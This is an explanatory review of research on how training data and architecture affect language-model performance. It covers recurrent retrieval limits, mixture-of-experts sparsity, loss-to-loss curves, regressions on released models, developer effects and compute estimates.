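The last column comes from a simple test. The prompt gives five people's birth years in ordinary sentences, scattered through unrelated Wikipedia text, and ends with a question about the first person's birth year. Guessing among the five years would score 20%. Without the Wikipedia text, every model scored at least 99%.

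With 500 tokens of unrelated text, the transformers still scored at least 99.5%, while the weakest recurrent model, at 1.3 billion parameters, fell to 72.5%. Allen-Zhu describes this as an inability to retrieve reliably from 500 tokens. That description is harsh for the larger recurrent models, which got 95% to 98% right at 8 billion parameters. The gap is much clearer at 2,000 tokens, where no recurrent model scored above 73.3%. At 4,000 tokens, the best 8-billion-parameter recurrent model scored 50.2%, while the transformer with Canon layers scored 94.6%.

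Lack of memory is an unlikely cause. The table in each recurrent layer of the 8-billion-parameter models holds about a million numbers, far more than five names and dates need. But the question comes last, so a recurrent model has to learn to preserve the birth years while 2,000 tokens of other text pass through the same table. A transformer keeps every token, so it doesn't have to learn this. The recurrent models improved with size, and much longer training might close the gap.

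The benchmark average doesn't reveal the problem because most of its questions test knowledge stored in the parameters, where recurrent models are strong. In Allen-Zhu's earlier experiments with invented biographies, recurrent models stored about 40% more knowledge per parameter than transformers. Loss doesn't reveal the problem either, since all the 8-billion-parameter recurrent models predicted Wikipedia text better than the plain transformer did but were worse at finding the birth year. They also got nearly perfect scores on a popular retrieval test that hides a "special magic number" in a long text. The sentence containing that number is easier to find than a birth year because it stands out from the surrounding text.

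Average scores also understate the benefit of Canon layers. In a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens, the layers raised the 13-benchmark average by 1.2 points and the BABILong score by 9.3.

Olmo Hybrid keeps full attention in a quarter of its layers, which may be why it does well on long texts. Its final scores still hint at the same trade-off. The final base models have similar averages on general question answering, 72.9 for the hybrid and 72.5 for Olmo 3. Within that average, the hybrid did better on two tests of remembered facts, by 3.7 points on Jeopardy questions and 2.3 on Natural Questions. It did worse on two tests that supply a passage to read, by 5.4 points on CoQA and 1.5 on SQuAD. But the hybrid scored 1.4 points higher on a third reading test, DROP, so the evidence for a trade-off is suggestive at best.

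A doctor who asks a model about a well-known drug relies on its stored knowledge, while a doctor or lawyer who pastes in a patient's notes or a contract relies on its ability to find the right line. For these users, that difference matters more than the model's average score.

### More experts, more facts

Adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model increases its total number of parameters but leaves the computation per token almost unchanged. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi et al., 2024) found that extra experts improved memorisation more than reasoning.

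Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) found in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* that adding experts beyond a certain point can make reasoning worse. They trained many models on the same 125 billion tokens of web pages, mathematics, scientific text and a little code. The models had 8 to 256 experts per layer and used 2 to 16 of them on each token.

Adding experts kept lowering the training loss and raising scores on trivia questions and on HellaSwag, the common-sense test. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, scores rose at first and then fell, even though the loss was still improving. Models that used more experts per token did better at mathematics even when their training loss was the same. With a fixed amount of computation per token, the largest number of experts tried was best for trivia, but a smaller number was often best for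 mathematics. Fewer experts were better for mathematics only in models that used a lot of computation per token. In models that used less, extra experts improved both trivia and mathematics.

Nakamura and colleagues found the same pattern in code as in mathematics. They trained a separate set of models on 95 billion tokens of Python and 30 billion tokens of web text. Once the models used enough computation per token, having too many experts lowered their scores on two sets of programming problems.

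The researchers suggest two reasons. Reasoning benefits from computation on each token, which extra experts don't add. Extra experts also divide the same text among more parameters, so each expert learns from less of it. Mathematics scores peaked at about 20 training tokens per parameter, counting all the parameters, or about 6 billion parameters for 125 billion tokens. Trivia scores kept improving in larger models. This agrees with what Roberts and colleagues found for dense models, where knowledge tasks benefited more from extra parameters and code tasks benefited more from extra text.

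Nakamura and colleagues trained the models further with reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems. Separately, they had each model answer every problem 128 times and took the most common answer. Both methods raised scores, but the models with too many experts still did worse than those with fewer.

The penalty may not apply to current commercial-scale models, which train on far more text. According to Merrill and colleagues, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano has about 30 billion parameters in total and trained on 25 trillion tokens. That is over 800 tokens per parameter, so its experts are much less likely to have too little training text. Nakamura and colleagues note that with a larger corpus, the best design for reasoning could have more experts. Their experiments support only the claim that when text is limited, extra experts improve factual knowledge but, past a certain point, worsen mathematics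 and code.

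## Which matters more when data and architecture are varied together?

Replacing one web corpus with another usually changes a small model's test scores more than replacing a transformer with a recurrent network. This holds in most experiments that vary both data and architecture, though the size of the difference depends on how much the researchers change each one. In these experiments, the data also has more influence on which tests a model is relatively good at, while architecture mainly affects how quickly it learns.

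### Loss-to-loss curves

A researcher can measure a model's loss on two texts, such as web pages and the correct answers to exam questions, and plot the two losses as a point, with web loss on the horizontal axis and exam loss on the vertical. Both losses usually fall during training, so the point moves down and to the left. The points from a whole training run trace a loss-to-loss curve.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied these curves using more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. They found that a shifted power law fits the curves well:

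L_y ≈ K × (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x and L_y are the losses on the two texts. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses a model trained on a given corpus could reach on them with unlimited size and training. K and κ set the steepness and bend of the curve. The researchers first estimated E_x and E_y from how each loss fell with more parameters and tokens, then fitted K and κ to 200 to 800 checkpoints for each set-up.

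In an invented example, E_x is 2, E_y is 3, K is 2 and κ is 0.5. A model with a web loss of 3 then has an exam loss of 5. If more training lowers its web loss to 2.25, its exam loss falls to 4, and the model has moved along the curve. If a different corpus lowers K to 1.6, a model trained on it has an exam loss of 3.8 at the same web loss of 2.25. This model is on a different curve, because the exam loss at that web loss was 4 on the old one.

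### Llama and Mamba on three corpora

Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained models with 59 million to 420 million parameters. Some were transformers based on Meta's Llama design, and others were Mamba models, which are recurrent. The training corpora were C4, a cleaned collection of web pages; FineWeb-Edu, web pages selected for educational value; and the Pile without its copyrighted parts. The researchers also included published models with up to 20 billion parameters, most trained on the Pile. They didn't have every combination of corpus, architecture and tokenizer, so they compared models that differed in one of the three and matched on the other two.

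The factors can be compared by the area between the fitted curves, measured over losses from 0 to 2 bits per byte. Changing the corpus gave an area of 0.22. Changing the architecture, model size, length of the training passages or optimizer settings gave 0.02 each, and changing the tokenizer gave 0.01. Dividing by the width of the range, 2, gives an average gap of about 0.11 bits per byte for data and 0.01 for architecture. These figures are rough, because the range includes losses far lower than any real model reaches.

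The elevenfold difference also depends on which changes the researchers chose. Replacing FineWeb-Edu with C4 changes nearly all the text, whereas removing duplicate documents from the Pile moved the curve only slightly. Some published models lay clearly off the curve for their corpus. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect the cause is weight tying, a design choice in which a model uses the same table of numbers to read tokens and to predict them. If they are right, some architectural changes do shift the curve.

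Their results for individual tests are more useful for comparing domains than the averages. These are the losses of models with about 420 million parameters after about 8 billion tokens, where lower is better:

| Training corpus | Architecture | FineWeb-Edu pages | ARC-Easy (school science) | MMLU (exam questions) | HellaSwag (everyday situations) | PIQA (physical common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
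| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 5.27 | 2.14 | 3.01 | 3.94 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 5.73 | 2.24 | 3.02 | 3.96 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.32 | 6.07 | 4.51 | 3.23 | 4.14 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.32 | 5.96 | 4.46 | 3.26 | 4.18 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 6.34 | 5.04 | 2.94 | 3.73 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.29 | 6.25 | 5.33 | 2.95 | 3.76 |

The models trained on the Pile and on C4 predict FineWeb-Edu pages about equally well, but they have different strengths. With Mamba, the Pile model's loss is 0.27 lower than the C4 model's on school science and 0.41 higher on physical common sense, so the gap between the models changes by 0.68 from one test to the other. With Llama, it changes by 0.71. The choice of corpus therefore had nearly the same effect on relative strengths in two very different architectures.

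Architecture also affected loss on one test, school science. When both models were trained on FineWeb-Edu, Mamba's loss on this test was 0.46 lower than Llama's, although their losses on FineWeb-Edu pages were the same. A slightly smaller pair differed by 0.36. Both gaps are larger than the gap on that test between models trained on the Pile and on C4. When trained on either of those two corpora, Llama was ahead by about 0.1, so Mamba does not have a general advantage in science.

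MMLU has the largest differences in the table, but its losses are hard to interpret for models of this size. Mamba trained on FineWeb-Edu had an MMLU loss of 3.26 with 368 million parameters and 2.14 with 421 million, although its loss on FineWeb-Edu pages fell only from 2.98 to 2.90. A drop that large may come from learning the answer format, in which case it is weak evidence that the larger model knows the subjects better.

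### Reaching the same point sooner

Two architectures can share a curve and still not be equally good. More compute lowers the web loss, and a lower web loss goes with a lower exam loss, but the curve describes only the second relationship. In the invented example, one architecture might reach a web loss of 2.25 after 100 billion tokens and another after 50 billion. Both would then have an exam loss of 4, but a developer who could train on only 50 billion tokens would get a better model from the second.

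Mayilvahanan and colleagues accept this, and advise developers to choose the architecture that trains most efficiently. Their results therefore support the claim that data has more influence than architecture on how web loss translates into test loss, but not the broader claim that data matters more to a model's final accuracy.

Given the data mixing laws, we would also expect data to shift the curve. The shift is not always an improvement. In the table, moving from the Pile to C4 helps on common sense but hurts on school science.

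Whether architectures share a curve also depends on the tests. The nine tests in this study cover common sense and exam questions, with no separate tests of code, mathematics or long documents. Architecture did change how loss related to accuracy on school mathematics in Nakamura and colleagues' mixture-of-experts models, and on finding facts in a prompt in Allen-Zhu's recurrent models.

Olmo Hybrid, the partly recurrent counterpart of Olmo 3, allows a test at a larger scale. It needed 49% fewer tokens than Olmo 3 to reach the same MMLU accuracy, but Merrill and colleagues found that it needed only 35% fewer to reach the same loss on web pages. On six other benchmarks, the reduction ranged from 19% to 58%. The hybrid therefore matched Olmo 3's MMLU accuracy while its web loss was still higher, so the two models do not follow the same curve relating web loss to MMLU accuracy.

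The gap between 35% and 49% corresponds to a tiny difference in loss, because loss falls very slowly late in training. The hybrid's final loss was about 2.14, and by Merrill and colleagues' fitted scaling law, its loss falls by only about 0.008 between 51% and 65% of the way through a 6-trillion-token run. At four or five bytes per token, 0.008 is about 0.003 bits per byte, less than a third of the average gap between architectures in Mayilvahanan and colleagues' fits. The hybrid could therefore be on a slightly different curve without contradicting their results. Random variation in MMLU accuracy between checkpoints could also produce much of the gap.

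A small real shift is plausible, since recurrent models stored more facts per parameter in Allen-Zhu's experiments and MMLU depends heavily on stored facts. The results for code are harder to dismiss as noise. The hybrid finished pretraining with a lower web loss than Olmo 3 but a lower score on code, which would not happen if both models were on the same curve. However, the hybrid also trained on a newer data mix, and changing the data is the most reliable way to move a model to another curve, so these results can't separate the effect of architecture from that of data.

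### Seven recipes and seven corpora

An experiment published in September 2026 compared the two factors more directly. The researchers chose one open training recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models using combinations of recipe and corpus. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and include the optimizer and learning-rate schedule as well as the architecture. The corpora range from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and uses more sophisticated filtering.

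The researchers expressed each improvement as a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = compute the old version needs ÷ compute the new version needs

Both versions have to reach the same average score on ten benchmarks, most of them multiple choice. With up to 10¹⁹ operations per run, six years of better data gave a multiplier of 12.0, or about 1.51 a year, and six years of better recipes gave 3.7, or about 1.24 a year.

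To check whether the two kinds of improvement depend on each other, the researchers trained all 49 combinations at a budget of 3.16 × 10¹⁸ operations and fitted a simple model:

score = overall average + effect of the recipe + effect of the corpus

If this model is right, a recipe that adds two points on the 2019 corpus also adds two points on the 2025 corpus. The model explained 88% of the variance in the scores. The other 12% combines random variation with any extra benefit from pairing a particular recipe with a particular corpus, and one run per combination is too few to separate the two.

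The separate gains combine less neatly when measured in compute. If the gains of 12.0 and 3.7 multiplied, using the newest recipe and the newest corpus together would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 44. The measured joint improvement was a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Either the gains overlap, or converting scores into compute distorts their sizes. Either way, the two numbers are better evidence of whether data or architecture matters more than of exactly how much each contributed.

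The researchers warn against concluding that work on architecture was unimportant. Their largest runs used about 1/25,000 of the compute used to pretrain the smaller Olmo 3 model. Tiny models have little capacity to waste on poor text, so careful filtering probably helps them more than large ones. A large model also needs trillions of tokens, and very strict filtering can leave so little text that the model must train on it many times.

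Many architectural changes were meant to make large training runs possible. Some keep the training of a big network stable, and others, such as mixture-of-experts designs, reduce the compute it needs. Small runs benefit little from either. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that most software progress in AI might come from better data, but also that much of the measured gain might come from a few algorithmic changes that help more at larger scales. If the second is true, small experiments underestimate the contribution of architecture.

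The set-up also excluded gains from better tokenizers and better handling of long documents, because every model used the same tokenizer and read at most 2,048 tokens at a time. Some of the newer corpora were built with classifiers that predict which text will improve a model's performance. If their developers judged performance with benchmarks like the ten in this experiment, part of the gain from these corpora may come from selecting text that suits those benchmarks.

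### Better corpora at one architecture

NVIDIA tested corpora at a much larger scale, training models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. Allen-Zhu reports that, over ten benchmarks, the model trained on NVIDIA's own Nemotron-CC averaged 3 points more than one trained on DCLM, another filtered web corpus, and 7 points more than one trained on FineWeb-Edu. All three come largely from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and differ mainly in how their makers selected and processed the pages. Nemotron-CC also includes text that language models rewrote.

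These differences are larger than the 0.8-point gain from Canon layers at the same size and number of tokens. But Allen-Zhu's plain transformer, also trained on 1 trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC, beat NVIDIA's by 2.5 points on the ten benchmarks. Allen-Zhu attributes this to a more careful choice of learning rate. Tuning the learning rate therefore helped nearly as much as replacing DCLM with Nemotron-CC, so a comparison of corpora or architectures can mislead if the researchers tuned one side better than the other.

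Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter model with Canon layers matched Meta's Llama 3.1 8B after training on one fifteenth as much text. The layers account for only a small part of that reduction. The difference in training data is probably the main cause of the rest, though Meta's training recipe also differed.

The best corpus depends on the length of the training run. According to NVIDIA's *Announcing Nemotron-CC*, models trained for 1 trillion tokens scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU with the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC than with DCLM. The full 6.3-trillion-token corpus only matched DCLM on MMLU, but it has four times as much unique text from real pages, so it is more useful for a run of 15 trillion tokens, in which a small corpus would repeat many times.

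More recent work uses language models to extract the text as well as filter it. *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) replaces the usual extraction rules and filters with a language model. The model reads a page's raw code and a written description of useful training text, then either writes out clean text or discards the page. From the same pool of Common Crawl pages, this method produced 13.5 times as many training tokens as DCLM's and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's.

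Training on the new text lowered bits per byte on two sets of tests, by up to 12.9%, for models with 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters. Liang also trained a set of small, fast models to imitate the language model, so that the method would be practical for the whole web. The small models agreed with the language model on 94.6% of decisions about which pages to keep. Surprisingly, using them lowered the best bits per byte of the 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameter models by a further 5.3% to 9.1%.

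*ReScraper* (2026) takes a similar approach, using a single 0.6-billion-parameter model to extract and clean the text. Its corpus improved a 2.8-billion-parameter model's results by a relative 3.8% over the best competing corpus. The hybrid design lowered bits per byte by at most 2.9% in Merrill and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter models. The tests differ, and 12.9% is the best of several results, but the comparison again suggests that data matters more.

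In these experiments, "data" means more than the mix of topics. A new extraction method can change each topic's share by keeping pages that older filters discarded, but it also changes how clean and complete each page is. A developer could therefore have a better corpus than a competitor without a larger share of text from any particular domain. None of these comparisons holds the mix of topics fixed.

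### Averages and specialist domains

A corpus that gives a model high average accuracy can give it low accuracy in a specialist domain, and vice versa. In the experiment with yearly recipes and corpora, models trained on the Pile did much worse than those trained on the older and simpler OpenWebText. The Pile includes medical papers, legal opinions, patents and code, but the ten benchmarks mostly consist of general questions in ordinary English. The specialist text took the place of more relevant pages in training. The Pile models might have done better than the OpenWebText models on a test of case law or programming, but the researchers didn't run one.

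A small average difference can also hide larger differences on individual tests. NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens and compared it with Llama 3.1 8B. The new model led by 5 points on MMLU and 3.1 points on ARC-Challenge, but by only 0.5 points on average over ten tasks. If those two tests are among the ten, the new model trailed by a total of about 3 points on the other eight, so its advantage was concentrated in exam questions. However, the two models' training differed in more than data.

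Merrill and colleagues give separate results for mathematics, code and several kinds of question answering, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues show curves for individual tests. The experiment with yearly recipes uses a single average score. No experiment that varies both data and architecture has a separate score for law. The closest is MMLU, which combines law and medicine with dozens of other subjects.

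## What can be inferred by comparing models that already exist?

Comparisons of released models show how scores vary with compute, with the developer and, where the developer publishes it, with the training mix. They seldom show that a developer's data caused its models' scores. Each developer tends to have its own corpus, but it also has its own tuning methods and engineers, so the effects of each are hard to separate.

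### Why a provider and its data are hard to separate

Researchers usually compare existing models using regression. They make a table with one row per model, listing its score and features such as training compute and the share of legal text in its training data. They then find the equation that best predicts the score from the features. A feature's coefficient is the predicted difference in score between models that differ by one unit in that feature but match on every other listed feature.

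An invented example shows the main weakness:

| Model | Provider | Training compute | Legal text in the mix | Law score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Small | A | 10²³ | 5% | 60 |
| A Large | A | 10²⁴ | 5% | 70 |
| B Small | B | 10²³ | 10% | 66 |
| B Large | B | 10²⁴ | 10% | 76 |

Ten times as much compute adds 10 points for either provider, so the effect of compute is clear. Provider B also leads by 6 points at both levels of compute. Its extra legal text might be the whole reason, in which case each percentage point of legal text is worth 1.2 points. Or legal text might be worth nothing and B might simply be better at training models. The regression equation is:

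score = a + 10 × log₁₀ C + c × r + v

Here C is compute, r is the percentage of legal text, c is the value of one percentage point of it, and v is B's advantage for all other reasons. Any values with 5c + v = 6 fit the table perfectly. Statisticians call this problem collinearity. Adding more models from the same two providers wouldn't solve it if each provider kept the same training mix. Leaving v out of the equation hides the problem, because c then comes out at 1.2 whatever the real cause.

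A model from B with only 5% legal text would help separate c from v. If it used 10²⁴ operations and scored 73, then c would be 0.6 and v would be 3. But when a provider changes its mix, it has usually built a new generation of models with new filters and tuning. Comparing providers that use the same corpus would also help, and several organisations have trained models on the Pile. The leading commercial providers don't publish their mixes, so r is unknown for them and only the combined 6 points can be estimated.

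### Ninety-two base models

Liu and colleagues filled in that column as well as they could for 92 base models released between 2019 and 2024. The models have 11 million to 110 billion parameters, and all are dense transformers. For each benchmark, the researchers built one predictor that used only the number of parameters and training tokens. They built another that could also use details of the architecture, the published data mix and the kind of text that the model generates. Both were sets of decision trees, which can pick up thresholds that a straight line would miss. The researchers then measured how far each predictor's guesses were from the real scores of models left out of the fitting:

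| Benchmark | Guessing the median score | Parameters and tokens | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| HumanEval (Python programming) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |

The figures are average errors in percentage points. The extra features reduced the error on every benchmark, by between 3% (on MathQA, a set of mathematics questions) and 28% (on LAMBADA).

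Most of the accuracy in predicting a model's scores still came from its size and the amount of text it was trained on. On MMLU, these two factors account for about 95% of the improvement over guessing the median score, which leaves little for architecture and other features of the data to explain. On HumanEval they account for about 76%, so programming scores depend more on factors other than scale than MMLU scores do. This fits the earlier experiments, in which knowledge depended heavily on the number of parameters.

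Better prediction doesn't prove that the extra features affect accuracy. If one model from a family is in the fitting set and another is in the test set, any feature that identifies the family will improve the prediction. An unusual share of code in the training data could identify a family in this way, even if the family's high scores came from its tuning or its filters.

Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to find out which features mattered. A Shapley value measures how much adding a feature changes a prediction, averaged over the orders in which the features could be added. The study's best-known result is that models with more than about 20–25% code in their training data did better on HumanEval, a coding test, but worse on tests of ordinary language, such as HellaSwag and LAMBADA. A share of 15–25% seemed to balance the two.

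They then checked this by experiment, which few observational studies do. They trained models with 460 million parameters on different mixes of Dolma, an open corpus, for 10 billion tokens each. The results largely agreed with the regression. About 8% code was best for the language tests alone, and 15–25% was best when code was counted too. Each model used only about one nine-thousandth of the pretraining compute of the smaller Olmo 3, and the researchers stopped each run a tenth of the way through its learning-rate schedule. They compared the models mainly by loss, as is usual at this size.

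The 15–25% range for code is therefore one of the better-supported findings from released models, but the best share depends on how much a developer values code relative to prose. A company building a programming assistant would reasonably choose more. Olmo 3's pretraining mix has 6.9% code, close to the best share for language alone, and its developers add more code in mid-training.

Liu and colleagues also found that models whose output looks more like web pages do worse on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In the check of this finding, accuracy fell as expected when the share of web text rose, but the loss was slightly lower at 50% web text than at 30%.

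### Small architectural effects, and publication bias

Most of the features that mattered in the 92-model study concerned data or scale. The exceptions were the type of normalisation, which keeps numbers inside the network in a workable range, and the method of encoding token positions. Both had noticeable effects on scores in some benchmarks.

Those effects could be exaggerated, because developers are more likely to release and publicise a model that does well. Liu and colleagues tested for one form of this bias. For each benchmark, they estimated the advantage of models with a given design choice, after allowing for parameters and tokens. They then checked whether the least precise estimates were also the largest, as they would be if people noticed noisy results only when they looked impressive. Extending that trend to an estimate with no noise gives a corrected effect.

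The corrected effects were 0.015 for rotary position encoding, 0.023 for a simplified normalisation called RMSNorm and 0.034 for grouped-query attention, which saves memory by sharing keys and values. If these are on the usual scale from 0 to 1, they are gains of 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points. Other choices had effects near zero.

Even these gains may not come from the architecture. All three choices became common at about the same time, while training data was also improving, and the correction accounts for parameters and tokens but not release date. No such test can account for failed models that were never released. The study also left out mixture-of-experts models and recurrent networks, so it is evidence only that the smaller design choices within dense transformers matter little.

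### Guessing a corpus from a model's own text

Many developers of open models publish the parameters but only a vague account of the data. Liu and colleagues tried to fill the gaps by having each base model generate text from only the marker that begins a document. They sampled 5,000 to 10,000 texts from each, using the model's own probabilities. Another language model then sorted the texts into web pages, code, books, reference works and academic writing.

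The method works because pretraining teaches a base model to match the probabilities in its training text. If a fifth of the training documents are code, a perfect model with an empty prompt would write code about a fifth of the time.

Where the real mix was known, the estimates followed it closely. For web text, the correlation between the generated share and the real share was 0.916. A human annotator agreed well with the automatic labels on 300 documents. Finer features, such as sentence length, matched the training data less well.

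But a high correlation doesn't mean that the shares are right, because the method would get the same correlation if it reported half of every model's true share. It also counts documents, while a mixing ratio counts tokens, so a source with very long documents will look smaller than it is. The five categories include neither law nor medicine, which is the most serious limit for a reader interested in those domains. Someone could sort the generated texts by topic instead, but if 1% of them were legal, the estimate of that share would rest on 50 to 100 texts per model.

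The method also needs a base model, because post-training changes what a model writes. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic generally offer only post-trained versions of their current models, so the method can't be used to infer the pretraining mix of the models people most often ask about.

The text a model generates can also give hints about its training data. Liu and colleagues found that recent models trained on synthetic data, such as Microsoft's Phi and Hugging Face's SmolLM, produce more question words, and that models that do so score better on some reasoning tests. Training on questions and answers might be the reason. But only a few model families show this pattern, and they share other features, such as carefully filtered training data and text written by stronger models.

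### Provider effects

A different approach is to give up on describing the data and estimate the effect of the provider as a whole. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and fitted:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β_c × log₁₀ C + δ_period + ν_developer + ε

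Here y is the score, corrected for guessing, and C is training compute, calculated with the 6ND formula. The term δ is the same for every model released in a given period, ν is the same for every model from a given developer, and ε is the remainder for the individual model. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

Mertens and colleagues found that compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, the developer 14% and the release period about 7%. None of the three explained the remaining 47%. When they looked only at 122 models from ten major developers, compute explained 45%.

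The coefficient on compute was 0.789, so tenfold more compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds. This allows any other effect to be converted into compute:

compute factor = 10^(ν ÷ 0.789)

A factor of 10 means that a developer's models score as well as models from small developers, the baseline group, with ten times the compute. These are some of the results, with the factors worked out from the published coefficients:

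| Developer | Effect (log-odds) | Standard error | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 | 0.07 | 62 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 0.09 | 61 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.69 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 0.66 | 9 |
| Meta | 0.54 | 0.28 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 0.22 | 2 |

The provider effects in this table don't rank training data alone, because they can also reflect fine-tuning methods, teacher models and good engineering, as Mertens and colleagues note. Microsoft's high place may well be partly due to the synthetic text used to train its Phi models. But stronger models generated much of that text, and Microsoft's total doesn't include the compute used to train them.

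Differences in final scores also reflect post-training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports figures from Anthropic for three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. Their pretraining losses were nearly identical, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capability index. The 10-point gain did not come from a better fit to the pretraining text, but a regression on final scores would still include it in the effect estimated for Anthropic.

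Many models in the sample also come from developers who didn't choose the pretraining data. The 770 models taken from the main leaderboard are built on only 211 base models, so most are fine-tuned versions. When a small developer fine-tunes one of Meta's models, a model pretrained on Meta's data ends up in the group that Meta is compared with.

The effects for OpenAI and Anthropic are also very uncertain. A rough 95% interval for Anthropic's compute factor runs from 0.2 to nearly 400. This is probably because these companies' models use far more compute than most of the sample, so a slightly steeper compute slope would eliminate their apparent advantage.

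Nvidia's small standard error is probably misleading too. Among models with above-median compute, Nvidia ranks last of the ten major developers, at least 2 log-odds behind each of the others, so a single fixed effect evidently doesn't fit both its small and large models. The small ones may do well because Nvidia makes some of them by shrinking larger models, a form of distillation, rather than because of its corpus.

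Models from the same company differ widely in compute efficiency. Among models from the ten major developers, those at the 90th percentile of ε were 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th, after adjusting for developer and date. This is about 1.27 in log-odds, enough to raise a score from 35% to 65%. If a company's models differed from other companies' models mainly because of its corpus, they should be more alike than this.

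Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in the MATH set. The developer mattered somewhat more than on MMLU-Pro, and the spread in efficiency between individual models rose from 41-fold to 186-fold. They suggest that some developers targeted mathematics. This is the closest their study comes to measuring domain strength, and it suggests that general efficiency doesn't fully explain how well a model does in a given domain.

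The comparison still doesn't show how developers targeted mathematics. Either mathematical text in pretraining or fine-tuning on worked solutions would raise these scores. The prompts also differed. For most open models, the prompt included four solved examples, but the scores that Mertens and colleagues added for some proprietary and larger open models came from prompts with none. Part of the difference between developers in mathematics could therefore come from differences in testing.

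### If the compute figures are too high

Developers of proprietary models rarely publish their training compute, so Mertens and colleagues used outside estimates for 16 models. In December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there, who had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ operations for Anthropic's Opus 4 models, then worked through what a figure four times lower would imply.

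An overestimate of compute makes a provider look less efficient than it is. The regression expects a higher score from a model with more compute. If the recorded compute is too high, the expected score is too high as well, and the provider effect, which is the actual score minus the expected one, comes out too low. When the recorded figure is k times the true one:

error in the provider effect = −0.789 × log₁₀ k

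If the estimates are k times too high, the correction multiplies the compute factor by k. For example, if the estimates for Claude models were three times too high, Anthropic's factor would rise from about 9 to about 26, and its effect from 0.74 to 1.12.

This assumes the compute slope stays fixed. Correcting the estimates could also make the slope steeper, since the affected models lie at the far end of the range, and a steeper slope would reduce Anthropic's gain. The slope would probably change only modestly, because just 16 of the 809 models are affected. If the estimates for every proprietary developer were too high by the same factor, those developers would all move up together, and only the gap between them and the open developers would grow.

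Kaplan's statement is about models from 2026, which are later than the sample. There is one piece of evidence from the sample's period. According to a note quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, would not count as a 10²⁶-operation model. This suggests that the error is in the same direction, but not how large it is.

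Anthropic has an interest in appearing efficient. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their figures.

The same error would affect the study's most striking conclusion, that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. This conclusion relies on an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took 10^27.6 operations to train, about 5,000 times as many as Meta's Llama 2 70B. According to the regression, that increase should have raised the log-odds by 2.9, but the total improvement was only 2.5. GPT-4.5 therefore looks inefficient for an OpenAI model, but it would also look that way if its compute had been overestimated. In that case, the analysis would attribute to compute some gains that came from data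 or technique. But when Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 estimates, compute was still the main driver of progress at the frontier.

Correcting the estimate makes the provider effect larger, but the effect still combines the same factors, so none of this would show that Anthropic has better data.

### One general dimension and a little "Claudiness"

The regressions so far take one benchmark at a time, but measuring domain strength takes several at once.

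Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for such patterns. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. In the earlier invented example of two models tested in law and medicine, model A's average lead would belong to a general component, and the difference between its leads in the two fields would belong to a component that contrasts law with medicine.

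A general component captured about half of the variation in the data behind Epoch AI's capability index, which combines 39 benchmarks. The component's listed weights were all positive and fairly similar across science questions, programming and mathematics, so a model that is good at one of these is usually good at the others.

One further component was borderline significant when Epoch AI compared it with what random data would produce. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or carries out office tasks, and negative weights to video understanding, a visual test and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models from 2024 and 2025. The five lowest were all from OpenAI.

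It might as well be "GPT-ness" with the sign reversed, since the component doesn't show which of the two groups is unusual.

The method may also exaggerate both components. Many models lacked scores on many benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with a weighted average of scores from the five most similar models. That makes models look more alike than they are, and a Claude model's missing scores may often be estimated from other Claude models. The analysis included only models with at least eight scores, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

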